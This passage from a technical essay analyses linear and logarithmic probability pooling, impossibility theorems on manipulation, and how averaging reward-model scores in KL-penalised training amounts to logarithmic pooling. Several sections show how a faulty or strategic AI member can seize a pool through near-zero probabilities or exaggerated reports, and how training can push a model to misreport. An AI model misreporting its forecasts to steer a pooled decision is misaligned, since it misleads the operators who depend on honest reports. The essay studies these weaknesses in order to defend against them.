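The linear pool gives the same answer whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling, because the average of two sums is the sum of the averages. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 showed that, with at least three outcomes, it is the only rule that has this property and also preserves unanimity. As Dietrich and List explain, the property means that an event's pooled probability depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. If D is the function that combines those probabilities, and a and b list the members' probabilities for two events that cannot both happen, then D(a + b) must equal D(a) + D(b), because pooled probabilities must also add up. Within the range from zero to one, only weighted sums satisfy this. With two outcomes the requirement is much weaker, and the logarithmic pool meets it too.

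The linear pool is not externally Bayesian, as the rain example showed, unless one member has all the weight. So the only rules that respect unanimity, survive merging and are externally Bayesian are those that always copy a single member. Pennock and Wellman credit this result to Genest. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, objected to judging pools by such tests because a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave as one person's beliefs should. The objection is stronger when the pool only summarises a panel than when a system acts on the pool and keeps updating it.

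*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that surviving merging is not even a virtue. In its example, Mr. X asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The answers about extraterrestrials reveal that one professor should get no weight, and merging them away would discard this information. Detailed reports can help an operator spot a faulty member, but the logarithmic pool does not use the detail this way, because c_G falls with any disagreement, whichever member is at fault.

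The linear pool also does not preserve calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 70%, for example, 70% of them occur. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Hora proved in 2004 that any mixture of two calibrated density forecasts is uncalibrated, apart from trivial cases. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera in 1995 and Ranjan and Gneiting in 2010 obtained corresponding results for discrete outcomes.

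The linear pool tends to be underconfident. Suppose one calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest, while another has no information and always gives 0.5. When the informed forecaster gives 0.9, the linear pool with equal weights is 0.7, although the event happens 90% of the time. The logarithmic pool with the same weights is 0.75, which is also underconfident.

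*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three normal forecasts, each with an expected variance of 3.5. A calibrated forecast's expected variance equals the expected squared error of its centre. Averaging the three centres reduces the expected squared error to 2.83, but the linear pool's expected variance rises to 4.17 because the mixture also includes the spread between the centres. The logarithmic pool has the same centre and keeps the variance at 3.5, which is closer to 2.83 but still too wide.

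The extra width of a linear pool can be useful. *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that Hora found linear pooling could improve calibration when the individual forecasts were overconfident. Weights that sum to more than one would sharpen a logarithmic pool but count shared evidence more than once.

### Choosing a divergence chooses the pool

KL divergence and squared distance are both additive Bregman divergences. Pettigrew proves that, when the candidate pool is the first argument, squared distance is the only member of this family whose minimiser is the linear pool, and generalised KL divergence is the only one that leads to the geometric mean. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* describes a similar pairing, in which each proper loss (one that rewards honest forecasts) has its own matching pool. The logarithmic pool matches the log loss.

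A minimum-KL argument for the logarithmic pool therefore still needs separate support. Pettigrew favors KL divergence mainly because it also supports Bayesian updating, whereas squared distance leads to updating rules that seem defective. Pettigrew also gives an accuracy argument for linear pooling. If a pooled forecast is not a linear pool of the members' forecasts, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. For example, with the forecasts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), each member expects a log loss of 1.046 from the logarithmic pool and 1.040 from the linear pool. Both arguments accept the members' reports as given, so neither provides a way to discount a bad report.

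### When every member gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every member benefits from joining a pool. They model a neural network as a pool of subagents, each with a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. Because training rewards networks for giving high log probability to their data, they take log P_i(x) as subagent i's utility from outcome x. A member gains if outcomes drawn from the pool give it a higher average utility than outcomes drawn from its own distribution. The gain equals

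H(P_i) − H(pool) − KL(pool||P_i)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

On a yes/no question, two members that disagree cannot both gain. A member gains only if the answer it rates above 0.5 gets an even higher probability from the pool. The pool's probability lies between those of the two members, so at least one of them loses. Under linear pooling, the members cannot all gain, however many outcomes there are. The linear pool's entropy is at least the weighted average of its members' entropies, so the weighted average of their gains cannot be positive.

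With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every member. For example, if two equally weighted members give A, B and C the probabilities (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.9, 0.01, 0.09), the pool is (0.9375, 0.03125, 0.03125), and each member's average utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318. Both members prefer A, and because they disagree about B and C, the pool gives A a higher probability than either of them did. If B and C are merged, the gain disappears. Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups, every choice of positive weights leaves at least one member worse off.

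These theorems concern the members' welfare, measured by their own log scores, not safety. If A is a harmful output, pooling raises its probability from 90% to 94%, yet both members count as better off. A safe pool may need to make some member worse off. If only one member favours harmful outputs, a pool that rarely produces them will usually leave that member with a lower score than it would have alone.

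## How far one member can move the pool

One member can take almost complete control of a logarithmic pool without a large weight. Suppose three equally weighted members forecast which of A, B and C will happen, and two give A a high probability. The third can still make the pool favor C by giving C a probability much closer to 1.

| Forecast | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agreeing member | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
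| Outlier | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.818 |
| Linear pool | 0.653 | 0.007 | 0.340 |

The logarithmic pool gives C a probability of about 0.82, although two of the three members each gave it 0.01. The linear pool gives C 0.34, and A still has the highest probability.

### How a near-veto becomes control

The normalising constant cancels in the ratio of C's probability to A's. Each of the two agreeing members assigns A 98 times the probability of C, while the outlier assigns C about a million times the probability of A. The logarithmic pool multiplies the three members' ratios and takes the cube root. The product is about 1,000,000 / (98 × 98), or 104, in favour of C. Its cube root is about 4.7, which matches the ratio of the pooled probabilities, 0.818 for C and 0.174 for A.

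*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* treats log-odds as units of evidence. If forecasters start from the same prior, the logarithmic pool is the forecast of an imaginary expert whose evidence has the average strength of the members' evidence. On this reading, the outlier's forecast implies more evidence than the other two members' forecasts combined, and the pooling rule includes no test of whether that evidence exists.

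The outlier's influence on the logarithmic pool comes from the near-zero probabilities it gives A and B. If it had reported (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), the pool would have given A 0.79 and C only 0.17. Raising its probability for C from 0.98 to 0.999998 is a change of only about 0.02, but its probability for A falls from one in a hundred to one in a million. The same change moves the linear pool's probability for C from 0.333 to 0.340.

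Lee and colleagues present the veto as an advantage of the logarithmic pool, because it lets any member block an outcome by giving it a tiny probability. But a member that vetoes every outcome except one effectively chooses the outcome. The agreeing members could have stopped the outlier only by giving C a comparably tiny probability, and 0.01 was not small enough.

Each time the outlier divides its probabilities for A and B by another thousand, the pooled odds of A against C fall by a factor of ten. When both probabilities are one in a billion, the pool gives C 0.98. Adding sound members makes it harder for the outlier to move the pool, but never impossible. With four agreeing members instead of two, the outlier's original forecast leaves A at 0.70. To make C as likely as A in a pool with 99 such members, the outlier would have to give C about 10^197 times the probability it gives A. No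 sensible forecaster would do that, but software that stores log probabilities can easily represent the ratio.

### The guarantees hold and do not help

The logarithmic pool in this example still has the smallest possible average KL divergence to the members. Its divergence is 3.30 to each agreeing member and 2.01 to the outlier, for an average of 2.87. This average equals −log c, with c = 0.057, as the identity for the pool requires. The linear pool's average is 3.43.

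Minimising average divergence would favour the outlier even if the operator had to adopt one member's forecast unchanged. The outlier's forecast puts nearly all the probability on C and has a divergence of 4.6 from each of the other two members, which averages to 3.07 across all three. The agreeing members' forecast puts nearly all of it on A and has a divergence of 13.6 from the outlier, which averages to 4.52. The average depends on the size of each divergence as well as the number of members who disagree, and the outlier's single divergence is larger than the other two members' combined.

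Suppose A happens. The two agreeing members each have a log loss of 0.02 and the outlier has a log loss of 13.82, for an average of 4.62. The logarithmic pool's loss is 1.75, which beats the average by exactly the guaranteed 2.87. But that is still about 87 times the loss of either agreeing member, and it is higher than the linear pool's loss of 0.43.

If C happens instead, the logarithmic pool does better, with a loss of 0.20 against the linear pool's 1.08. The same sensitivity to near-vetoes is useful when members' confidence is justified. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* gives an example in which one expert reports (0.04%, 49.98%, 49.98%) and another (49.98%, 0.04%, 49.98%). Each seems to have found strong evidence against a different outcome. If both are calibrated, the remaining outcome should be very likely, and the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, compared with 50% from the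 linear pool.

Calibration limits the average harm from extreme forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives outcomes one chance in a million, they occur about once in a million such forecasts. If the forecaster has a weight of one third, each of these forecasts adds about 13.8/3 = 4.6 to the pool's loss before rescaling when the outcome occurs, but only 0.0000046 on average. The average can be much higher for a faulty or dishonest member, because the outcomes it rates as this unlikely may occur far more often.

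### A bound on bad outcomes, and how a member weakens it

The logarithmic pool does offer some protection against outcomes that a sound member considers very unlikely. For any event U, such as "the output is harmful",

pool(U) ≤ P_1(U)^(w_1) × … × P_m(U)^(w_m) / c

This follows from the earlier formula for a group of outcomes, because the factor for disagreement within the group is at most one.

Suppose three equally weighted language models each answer a dangerous request with the same refusal sentence at least half the time. One of them gives harmful answers a probability of one in a million, and the other two could give them as much as 0.5. The geometric mean of the three probabilities is at most 0.0063. The geometric mean for the refusal alone is at least 0.5, so the normalizing constant c is at least 0.5. The pool therefore gives harmful answers a probability of at most 1.3%, because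 one model gives them such a low probability.

This calculation depends on an outcome to which every member gives a reasonably high probability. A bad member can break this condition by giving almost no probability to the outcomes the others rate highest, which lowers c. In the example with A, B and C, when the outlier gives C 0.98, the product for C is 0.0461 and c is 0.269. Raising the outlier's probability for C to 0.999998 barely changes the product, to 0.0464, but lowers c to 0.057, so the pooled probability of C rises from 0.17 to 0.82. As the outlier's probabilities for A and B approach zero, c approaches the product for C and the bound approaches one, where it no longer limits the pooled probability.

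An operator can therefore rely on the bound only with some assurance that c will stay large. Monitoring c will reveal strong disagreement, but it won't show which member is at fault, because c falls whether a sound model vetoes a dangerous answer or a faulty model vetoes a safe one.

### What the linear pool guarantees instead

The linear pool's loss, as shown earlier, can exceed member i's by at most log(1/w_i), which is 1.10 with three equal weights.

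Members that agree can combine their weights in this bound. The two agreeing members have two thirds of the weight, so the linear pool's loss can exceed theirs by at most log(3/2), or 0.41, however extreme the outlier is. When A happens, the pool's loss exceeds theirs by almost this amount, because the outlier adds almost nothing to the pool's probability for A.

The guarantee also covers a series of questions if the linear pool combines the members' probabilities for entire sequences of outcomes. The pool's total loss then exceeds the best member's total by at most log(1/w_i), however long the series. The pool can be calculated one question at a time by multiplying each member's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights. After A happens once, the outlier's weight falls from one third to about one in two million.

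No method that sets the weights before seeing the forecasts can give the logarithmic pool a comparable guarantee against arbitrary forecasts. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* proves this with two experts, one of whom must receive at least half the weight. On the first question, that expert gives the true outcome a probability of e^(−T), where T is the number of questions, and the other gives it one half. The pool loses at least about T/2 on that question, or 50 if there are 100 questions, while the other expert loses 0.69. The other expert is perfect from then on, so the pool cannot catch up.

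One method avoids this if every expert is calibrated. Over T questions, its expected total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows roughly as √T × log T, so the average excess per question shrinks towards zero. This also holds if the experts are approximately calibrated, as long as none understates an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor. An exploitable member may well understate probabilities by far more than that, as the outlier did.

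The drawback of the linear pool's guarantee is that it preserves bad forecasts as well as sound ones. The pool gives a harmful event at least w_i times the probability that member i gives it. Suppose two sound models give a harmful answer odds of one to a million against a safe one, and a faulty model gives it odds of a million to one. With equal weights, the linear pool gives the harmful answer a probability of about one third. The logarithmic pool multiplies the three odds and takes the cube root, which gives odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%.

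If the faulty model raises its odds to 10^12 to one, the logarithmic pool gives the harmful answer a probability of 50%. At 10^18 to one, it gives 99%. The linear pool stays at one third throughout. The logarithmic pool is therefore safer only while the sound models' weighted log-odds against the harmful answer exceed the faulty model's weighted log-odds for it. Beyond that point, its probability for the harmful answer approaches 100% as the faulty model's odds rise.

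### Choosing a false report

The outlier discussed so far might just be broken, but a member that knows the others' reports can also choose its own to produce a particular result. Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, works out exactly what that member should report. An automated market maker is a program that uses a formula to price trades between assets that investors have deposited. In one common family, the formula gives the assets positive weights that sum to one, so combining the formulas that different investors prefer is mathematically the same as pooling probability forecasts.

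Let "others" stand for the weighted average of the other members' log-odds, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. On a yes/no question, the pool's log-odds are

w_i × report + (1 − w_i) × others

Setting this equal to the log-odds that member i believes, and solving for the report, gives

report = belief + ((1 − w_i) / w_i) × (belief − others)

The member exaggerates its disagreement with the others by a factor that depends on its weight. With three or more outcomes, the same formula applies to each outcome's log probability minus the average log probability over all outcomes.

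Suppose that, of five equally weighted forecasters, four give an event a probability of 0.30 and the fifth believes the probability is 0.60. In log-odds, these are −0.85 and 0.41. If the fifth reports its belief, the logarithmic pool is 0.355. To bring the pool to 0.60, it must add four times the gap of 1.25 to its belief, which gives log-odds of 5.42, or a reported probability of 0.996. Under the linear rule, a truthful report gives 0.36, and even a report of 1 gives only 0.44.

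Feys points out that the necessary misreport grows as 1/w_i, so a member with little weight must report something very close to certainty. This may make the lie easier to notice but does not prevent it, because every set of log-odds, however large, corresponds to valid probabilities.

If other members can respond, the exaggeration escalates. After the fifth forecaster reports 0.996, one of the four who believe 0.30 can bring the pool back to 0.30 by reporting 0.0008. The fifth can then restore 0.60 by reporting 0.99999. No pair of reports strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies both, because either forecaster can always move the pool exactly to its own belief. If one reports 1 and the other 0, the pool is undefined.

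### Feys's impossibility theorem

Feys uses the exact misreport to show that this weakness is hard to remove while keeping the logarithmic pool's other properties. The theorem applies to two or more members and three or more outcomes. It states that no pooling rule meets all of these conditions:

- It is externally Bayesian, so shared evidence has the same effect before and after pooling.
- If all members report the same distribution, the rule returns it.
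- It treats members anonymously, so exchanging their reports changes nothing.
- Small changes in the reports produce small changes in the pool.
- The pool depends on the reports.
- No member can bring the pool closer to its true belief by misreporting that belief.

"Closer" refers to the Aitchison distance, which is the Euclidean distance between the two distributions' log probabilities after subtracting each distribution's average log probability. The choice of distance matters little for the logarithmic pool, because the exact misreport reduces the distance to zero however it is measured.

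In the proof, Feys first uses Genest's theorem to show that the other conditions leave only logarithmic pools, then uses the misreport to show that any member with a weight strictly between zero and one can manipulate such a pool. Only a rule that gives one member all the weight prevents this, and that rule is not anonymous.

The list above omits a condition that Feys's proof takes over from Genest's theorem: before rescaling, an outcome's pooled probability may depend only on the members' probabilities for that outcome. Without it, the impossibility disappears. With three outcomes, for example, a rule could calculate two numbers for each member:

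u = log( P(A) / P(B) )

v = log( P(A) × P(B) / P(C)² )

The rule takes the median u and the median v across an odd number of members and converts them back into probabilities. Shared evidence shifts every member's u by the same amount, and every member's v by the same amount, so the rule is externally Bayesian. The squared Aitchison distance is half the squared difference in u plus a sixth of the squared difference in v. A member can't move either median towards its true value by misreporting, so it can't reduce the distance between its true opinion and the pool. The rule meets all six conditions.

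This rule has other defects. It treats C differently from A and B, and the pooled odds of A against C can depend on what members think about B. The market-maker version of the theorem explicitly rules out such dependence, and Feys lists dropping that requirement as one way to avoid the impossibility result. Like sensitivity to outliers, the weakness comes from the conditions that force fixed weights.

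With only two outcomes, there is a single ratio to pool and the difficulty goes away. Feys shows that the rules that are both fair and immune to misreporting take the median of the members' log-odds together with a set of fixed values, one fewer than the number of members. If half of the fixed values are plus infinity and half are minus infinity, they cancel out, leaving the ordinary median. For the five forecasters above, the median is 0.30. The fifth forecaster's estimate is already above it, so a higher report changes nothing and a lower one can only move the median further from its belief. Finite fixed values also prevent manipulation, but they don't move when members update on shared evidence, so the rule is not externally Bayesian.

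### Other definitions of manipulation

Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove a broader impossibility result by requiring more protection against manipulation. In their definition, a member can manipulate an event's pooled probability if some misreport moves it towards the member's own probability for that event. A rule must prevent this for every event, including combinations such as "A or B". When the events include more than a single event and its negation, the only rules that meet this requirement and preserve unanimous forecasts are those that always copy the same member.

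Their theorem does not assume external Bayesianity, or even anonymity. The proof first shows that under any non-manipulable rule, an event's pooled probability can depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. If the rule also satisfies unanimity, it must be a linear pool. But a member can manipulate a linear pool by overstating or understating a probability, unless one member has all the weight.

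The median rule based on u and v is consistent with this result because its protection is narrower. A member may be able to move the pooled probability of one event closer to its belief, but the distribution as a whole will then be no closer to that belief. Whether this protection is enough depends on whether a decision uses the probability of one event or the full distribution.

Medians can also contradict each other when quantities are linked. In an example from *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), three economists estimate productivity, employment and GDP. Their median productivity of €106,000 per worker and median workforce of 26 million imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but their median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. Dietrich and List prove that, for linked quantities of this kind, no anonymous rule that treats competing judgments evenly can always be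 both consistent and non-manipulable.

If a pool takes the median probability for each outcome and rescales the medians to sum to one, a member can still raise one outcome's probability by understating another's. Suppose three members give A, B and C the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). The medians are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.8, so rescaling gives A a probability of 0.50. The first member, whose own estimate for A is 0.6, can't raise the median for A, but it can lower the median for B. If it reports (0.73, 0.17, 0.10), the medians sum to 0.67 and A rises to 0.60.

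*Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) avoids rescaling when outcomes have a natural order, such as the severity of a volcanic eruption. One of its rules takes the median probability that the outcome will be at or below each level. These medians can't decrease from one level to the next, so they already define a valid distribution. No expert can move the pooled probability of crossing any threshold towards its own view by misreporting.

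If A, B and C are in order of severity, their rule pools the three forecasts above into (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The member that believes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) can't raise the pooled probability of A. It can lower the pooled probability of B from 0.5 to 0.3 by reporting (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). This would match its belief about B, but it would also move the pooled probability of "A or B" from 0.9, which it believes, to 0.7. The rule therefore suits decisions that depend on whether severity passes a threshold, such as whether to evacuate. It gives less protection when the decision depends on an intermediate outcome, and it does not apply to unordered outcomes such as alternative texts.

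These three works define manipulation by its effect on the pooled probabilities. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) instead specifies what members want and works out what they will report. In its model, a group uses a linear pool to decide how to invest shared wealth. All members want the group to be richer and have the same attitude to risk, but they disagree about the probabilities and know one another's beliefs. With logarithmic utility, each member wants the pool to equal its own belief.

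On a yes/no question with m members, the equilibrium pool is the median of the members' true beliefs together with the evenly spaced values 1/m, 2/m, …, (m−1)/m. For the five forecasters above, the evenly spaced values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the median of all nine numbers is 0.30. The member that believes 0.60 reports 1, and the other four can each report 0.125. The linear pool of these exaggerated reports is 0.30, while truthful reports would have given 0.36.

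Members can also manipulate the linear pool, but its limits on their influence lead to a stable result. Under the logarithmic rule, the same members with the same aims would keep escalating, because each could always exaggerate further. Under either rule, an operator who sees polarised reports can't conclude that the members' beliefs are equally polarised.

### When an AI member has a reason to misreport

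A member that can manipulate the pool may have no reason to do so. Dietrich and List note that whether people use an opportunity to manipulate depends on what they know about the others' judgments and on whether they care about truthfulness as well as the result. The same considerations apply to AI members. If an operator reads probabilities directly from a fixed model trained only to predict text, the forecasts may be badly wrong, but the model has no incentive to distort them to change the pooled result.

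Training a member on the pool's performance can distort its forecasts, even if the member has no goals of its own. Suppose four models are fixed at 0.30 for a class of events that happen 60% of the time, and a developer trains a fifth to minimise the pool's log loss. The loss is smallest when the pool is at 0.60, so training pushes the fifth model's output towards 0.996, the same number a strategic forecaster would choose. This output corrects for the other models' errors and is no longer a forecast. If the developer later corrects the other four to 0.60 without retraining the fifth, the pool overshoots to 0.80.

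Rewarding every member for the pool's accuracy does not make truthful reporting optimal either. If the reward is the pool's log score, each member's expected reward, by its own estimate, is highest when the pool matches its own belief, as in the investment game of Chambers and colleagues. Even members with the same harmless aim will therefore exaggerate when they believe the others are mistaken. A model with some other interest in the decision may also exaggerate, in a direction unrelated to its belief.

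The standard remedy is to score each member on its own report with a proper scoring rule such as the log score. Under the log score, a false report lowers a member's expected score by the KL divergence of its belief from the report, which is 1.50 if the fifth forecaster reports 0.996 instead of 0.60. A member whose only goal is to maximize its own score has no reason to misreport, whatever the pool does with the report.

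If it also cares about the pool, separate scoring reduces the exaggeration without eliminating it. Suppose the member values the pool's log score k times as much as its own. Setting the derivative of its expected payoff to zero gives

report − belief = k × w_i × (belief − pool)

where all the terms are now probabilities. With k = 1, the fifth forecaster reports about 0.65 and the pool is 0.36, barely above its truthful value. With k = 10, it reports 0.91 and the pool is 0.45. The exaggeration is zero only if k is zero or the pool already matches the member's belief. A small lie costs the member very little, because its expected score is flat near the truth, but it moves the pool straight away.

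Scoring also requires a known outcome. Laraki and Varloot designed their rules for cases where paying experts after the event is impractical, because the event is far in the future or a bad decision could be catastrophic. In such cases, an operator can still score an AI member on questions that resolve sooner and hope that it also reports truthfully on the others. But a member that can tell which questions will be scored could report truthfully on those and exaggerate on the rest.

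## Averaging reward scores as logarithmic pooling, and fitting the weights

Reward models produce scores, not probabilities, but training a language model on a score with a KL penalty turns the score into a probability distribution over outputs. Averaging the scores of several reward models gives the same result as pooling those distributions logarithmically.

### From a score to a distribution

Let p be the reference model, r(x) the score of output x, and β the strength of the KL penalty. Training looks for the distribution Q that maximises

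(average of r(x) under Q) − β × KL(Q||p)

Without the penalty, the best Q would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the score were perfect. With the penalty, the best Q is

π(x) = p(x) × exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

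where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove this, rearrange the formula into r(x) = β × log( π(x)/p(x) ) + β × log Z and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β × log Z − β × KL(Q||π)

Only the divergence depends on Q, and it is zero when Q equals π. Researchers call π the optimal policy for r. Korbak and colleagues interpret π as the result of applying Bayes' rule, with p as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

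If one output scores d points more than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(d/β). When β is 0.1, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

### The policy for an average score

Now suppose there are n reward models, and π_i is the optimal policy for the score r_i, with the same p and β each time. Leaving out constants that rescaling removes, the weighted geometric mean of the policies is

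π_1(x)^(w_1) × … × π_n(x)^(w_n) = p(x)^(w_1 + … + w_n) × exp( (w_1 × r_1(x) + … + w_n × r_n(x)) / β )

The weights sum to one, so the right side is p(x) times the exponential of the weighted average score divided by β, which is the optimal policy for the average score. Averaging the scores and training once therefore aims at the same distribution as training a separate policy on each score and pooling the policies. Experiments that train a policy on the mean score of an ensemble, with a KL penalty, therefore also test the logarithmic pool.

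Suppose β is 0.1 and one of five equally weighted reward models overrates an output by 2 points. The average score rises by 0.4, which multiplies the output's odds by e^4, or about 55. Training on the faulty model alone would multiply them by e^20, or about 485 million. If all outputs should get the same score and the reference model writes this one once in a million times, a policy trained on the faulty model alone would write it 99.8% of the time, while a policy trained on the average would write it about once in 18,000 times.

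Averaging has divided the faulty model's effect on the log-odds by five, but the factor would return to e^20 if the error were 10 points instead of 2, if β were lowered to 0.02, or if the five scores were added instead of averaged. The policies must also share the same β. Otherwise, the pool's exponent contains w_i × r_i/β_i, so a policy trained with a weaker penalty has more influence than its weight suggests.

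### Two different KL divergences

KL divergence appears twice in this argument. The training penalty measures how far the new policy moves from the reference model. The minimum-KL property of the pool concerns its distance from the members, which here are the single-reward policies. The two are related by

average of KL(Q||π_i) = KL(Q||p) − (average score under Q)/β + constant

where the average on the left uses the weights, and so does the score on the right. Minimising the left side is therefore the same problem as maximising the penalised average score.

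The pool can be close to its members but far from the reference model if the members share an error. If all five reward models overrate the one-in-a-million output by 2 points, all five policies produce it 99.8% of the time, and so does the pool. The pool's average divergence from the members is then zero, while its divergence from the reference model is about 13.8.

### Testing the equivalence on trained models

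The derivation assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained copies of a small language model on different rewards, pooled the copies, and compared the pool with a model trained directly on the combined reward.

With learned reward models, the pool achieved 78% to 108% of the directly trained model's gain in combined reward. On all 11 combinations, the directly trained model was closer in KL divergence to the pool than to the reference model. On mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers and response length, the pool's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's, while the best single-reward model's could differ from it by as much as 10 points.

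The match was worse when the training method departed from the theory. One method standardised the rewards, which discarded their scale. Its pools moved too little from the reference model until Hamidieh and colleagues increased the strength. Another method trained on fixed pairs of responses instead of the model's own new outputs. After a similar adjustment, its pools came close to the right reward, but only 13 of 32 were closer to the directly trained model than the reference model was.

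The pools also worked one token at a time, which only approximates pooling whole texts, as the earlier two-word example showed. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether a pool reproduces the directly trained model's rare failures. The evidence for the equivalence is therefore good for typical behaviour but weaker for the unusual outputs that matter most for exploitation.

### Why scale matters and offsets do not

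Adding 100 points to every output's score for a given prompt doesn't change the resulting probabilities, because it multiplies every exp(r/β) by the same factor, which rescaling removes. This helps because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between scores, so two models can agree on every comparison and still have very different average scores for the same prompt.

However, multiplying a reward model's scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that a score with a large variance can dominate a sum even if its weight is small. For example, a score with a standard deviation of 20 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 2 points of typical variation to the average, while a score with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.9 contributes only 0.9.

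Bradley–Terry scores have a natural unit, the log-odds of a preference, but their scale can still vary with the training data. If 99% of people prefer one answer to another, clean labels imply a difference of 4.6 points. If random errors flip a quarter of the labels, only 74.5% of them favor that answer, and the difference shrinks to 1.07. A model trained on cleaner labels therefore has more influence on the average, which is reasonable. But overfitting also exaggerates differences, so an overfitted model gets more influence than it should.

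One remedy is to standardise each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this so that no component dominates merely because of its scale. But standardising also removes differences in scale that the developer wanted. *What Broke & Why* found that standardising weakened the reward for correct answers until it counted no more than a minor reward for avoiding redundancy. Giving the minor rewards only when the answer was correct worked for a search agent.

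### Limiting the gain from one high score

Averaging lets a very high score from one reward model make up for a low score from another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change the scores before combining them so that this is harder. For each prompt, they choose a reference response that is good enough, with score r_ref, and replace r(x) with

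u(x) = log σ( r(x) − r_ref ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r(x) − r_ref) is the probability that a person prefers x to the reference response. If "good" means winning this comparison, u(x) is the log probability that x is good. Training on u with β = 1 then gives a distribution proportional to p(x) times that probability. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of the reference model's outputs given that they are good.

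Adding the transformed scores of several reward models multiplies their probabilities. If the judgements are independent for a given output, the product is the probability that the output is good in every respect, so the sum acts as a logical AND. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference response on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The log-odds add up to 4.39 for both responses, so their raw scores have equal sums. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed scores rank the balanced response higher, with a product 1.8 times as large.

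The transformation also limits the reward for very high scores, which may not reflect real quality. With β = 1 and raw scores, a response with a 99.9% chance of beating the reference gains a factor of 10 over one with a 99% chance. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. A reward model probably cannot distinguish such responses reliably.

In the example with five reward models, suppose the overrated output deserves the same score as the reference response. However large the error, it can raise the output's transformed score by at most log 2, or about 0.69. After averaging over the five models with β = 0.1, the error can multiply the output's odds by at most 4. With raw scores, a 2-point error multiplies the odds by about 55, and there is no limit for larger errors.

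The limit applies only to high scores. Far below the reference, log σ(z) is almost equal to z, so the transformation has little effect. If an output should score 10 points below the reference and one model overrates it by 2 points, its odds still rise by a factor of 55. A faulty model can also still come close to vetoing a good output by giving it a very low score.

Prompt-level offsets were harmless before, but they matter now because the transformation is not linear. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that using one fixed reference score for all prompts gave worse results than using the raw scores. Subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts.

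Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a language model to be helpful, harmless or both, and evaluated it with a larger reward model and a separate language model. For each single goal, transformed scores gave better results than raw scores at every distance from the reference model. Models trained on transformed scores also made less use of two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. When the model was trained for both goals, the sum of transformed scores beat the best weighted average of raw scores. They attribute the advantage near the reference model mainly to the AND effect, since there is little over-optimisation there.

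The AND interpretation suits reward models that measure different qualities. Five models trained to predict the same judgement are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would count one opinion five times. Averaging the transformed scores avoids this and keeps the limit on high scores.

Some systems take a geometric mean of the scores themselves instead of pooling the policies. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, rescales each score to between zero and one and then takes a weighted geometric mean. If two equally weighted scores are 1 and 0.0001, the combined score is 0.01, where an arithmetic mean would give about 0.5. The system sets a minimum of 0.0001 for each score so that no single score can reduce the combined score to zero.

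### Pooling the reference models

The reference model can also be a pool. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian et al., 2025) considers training with a penalty on the weighted average KL divergence from several reference models. By the identity for the logarithmic pool, this average equals the divergence from the pool plus a constant, so training against several reference models is the same as training against their logarithmic pool. The optimal policy is that pool times exp(r/β), rescaled.

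*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that KL-penalised training only reweights outputs that the reference model can already produce. With a logarithmic pool of reference models, an output that any one of them gives zero probability is therefore ruled out, however high its reward. A very low but nonzero probability gives partial protection. Suppose two reference models agree on almost everything, but one gives an overrated output a probability of 10^−6 and the other 10^−12. Their pool gives it about 10^−9. A reward error that multiplies its odds by e^20 raises this to about 33%, compared with 99.8% if the first model were the only reference.

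This protection has had little testing. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) points out that Aminian and colleagues' experiments used only two reference models.

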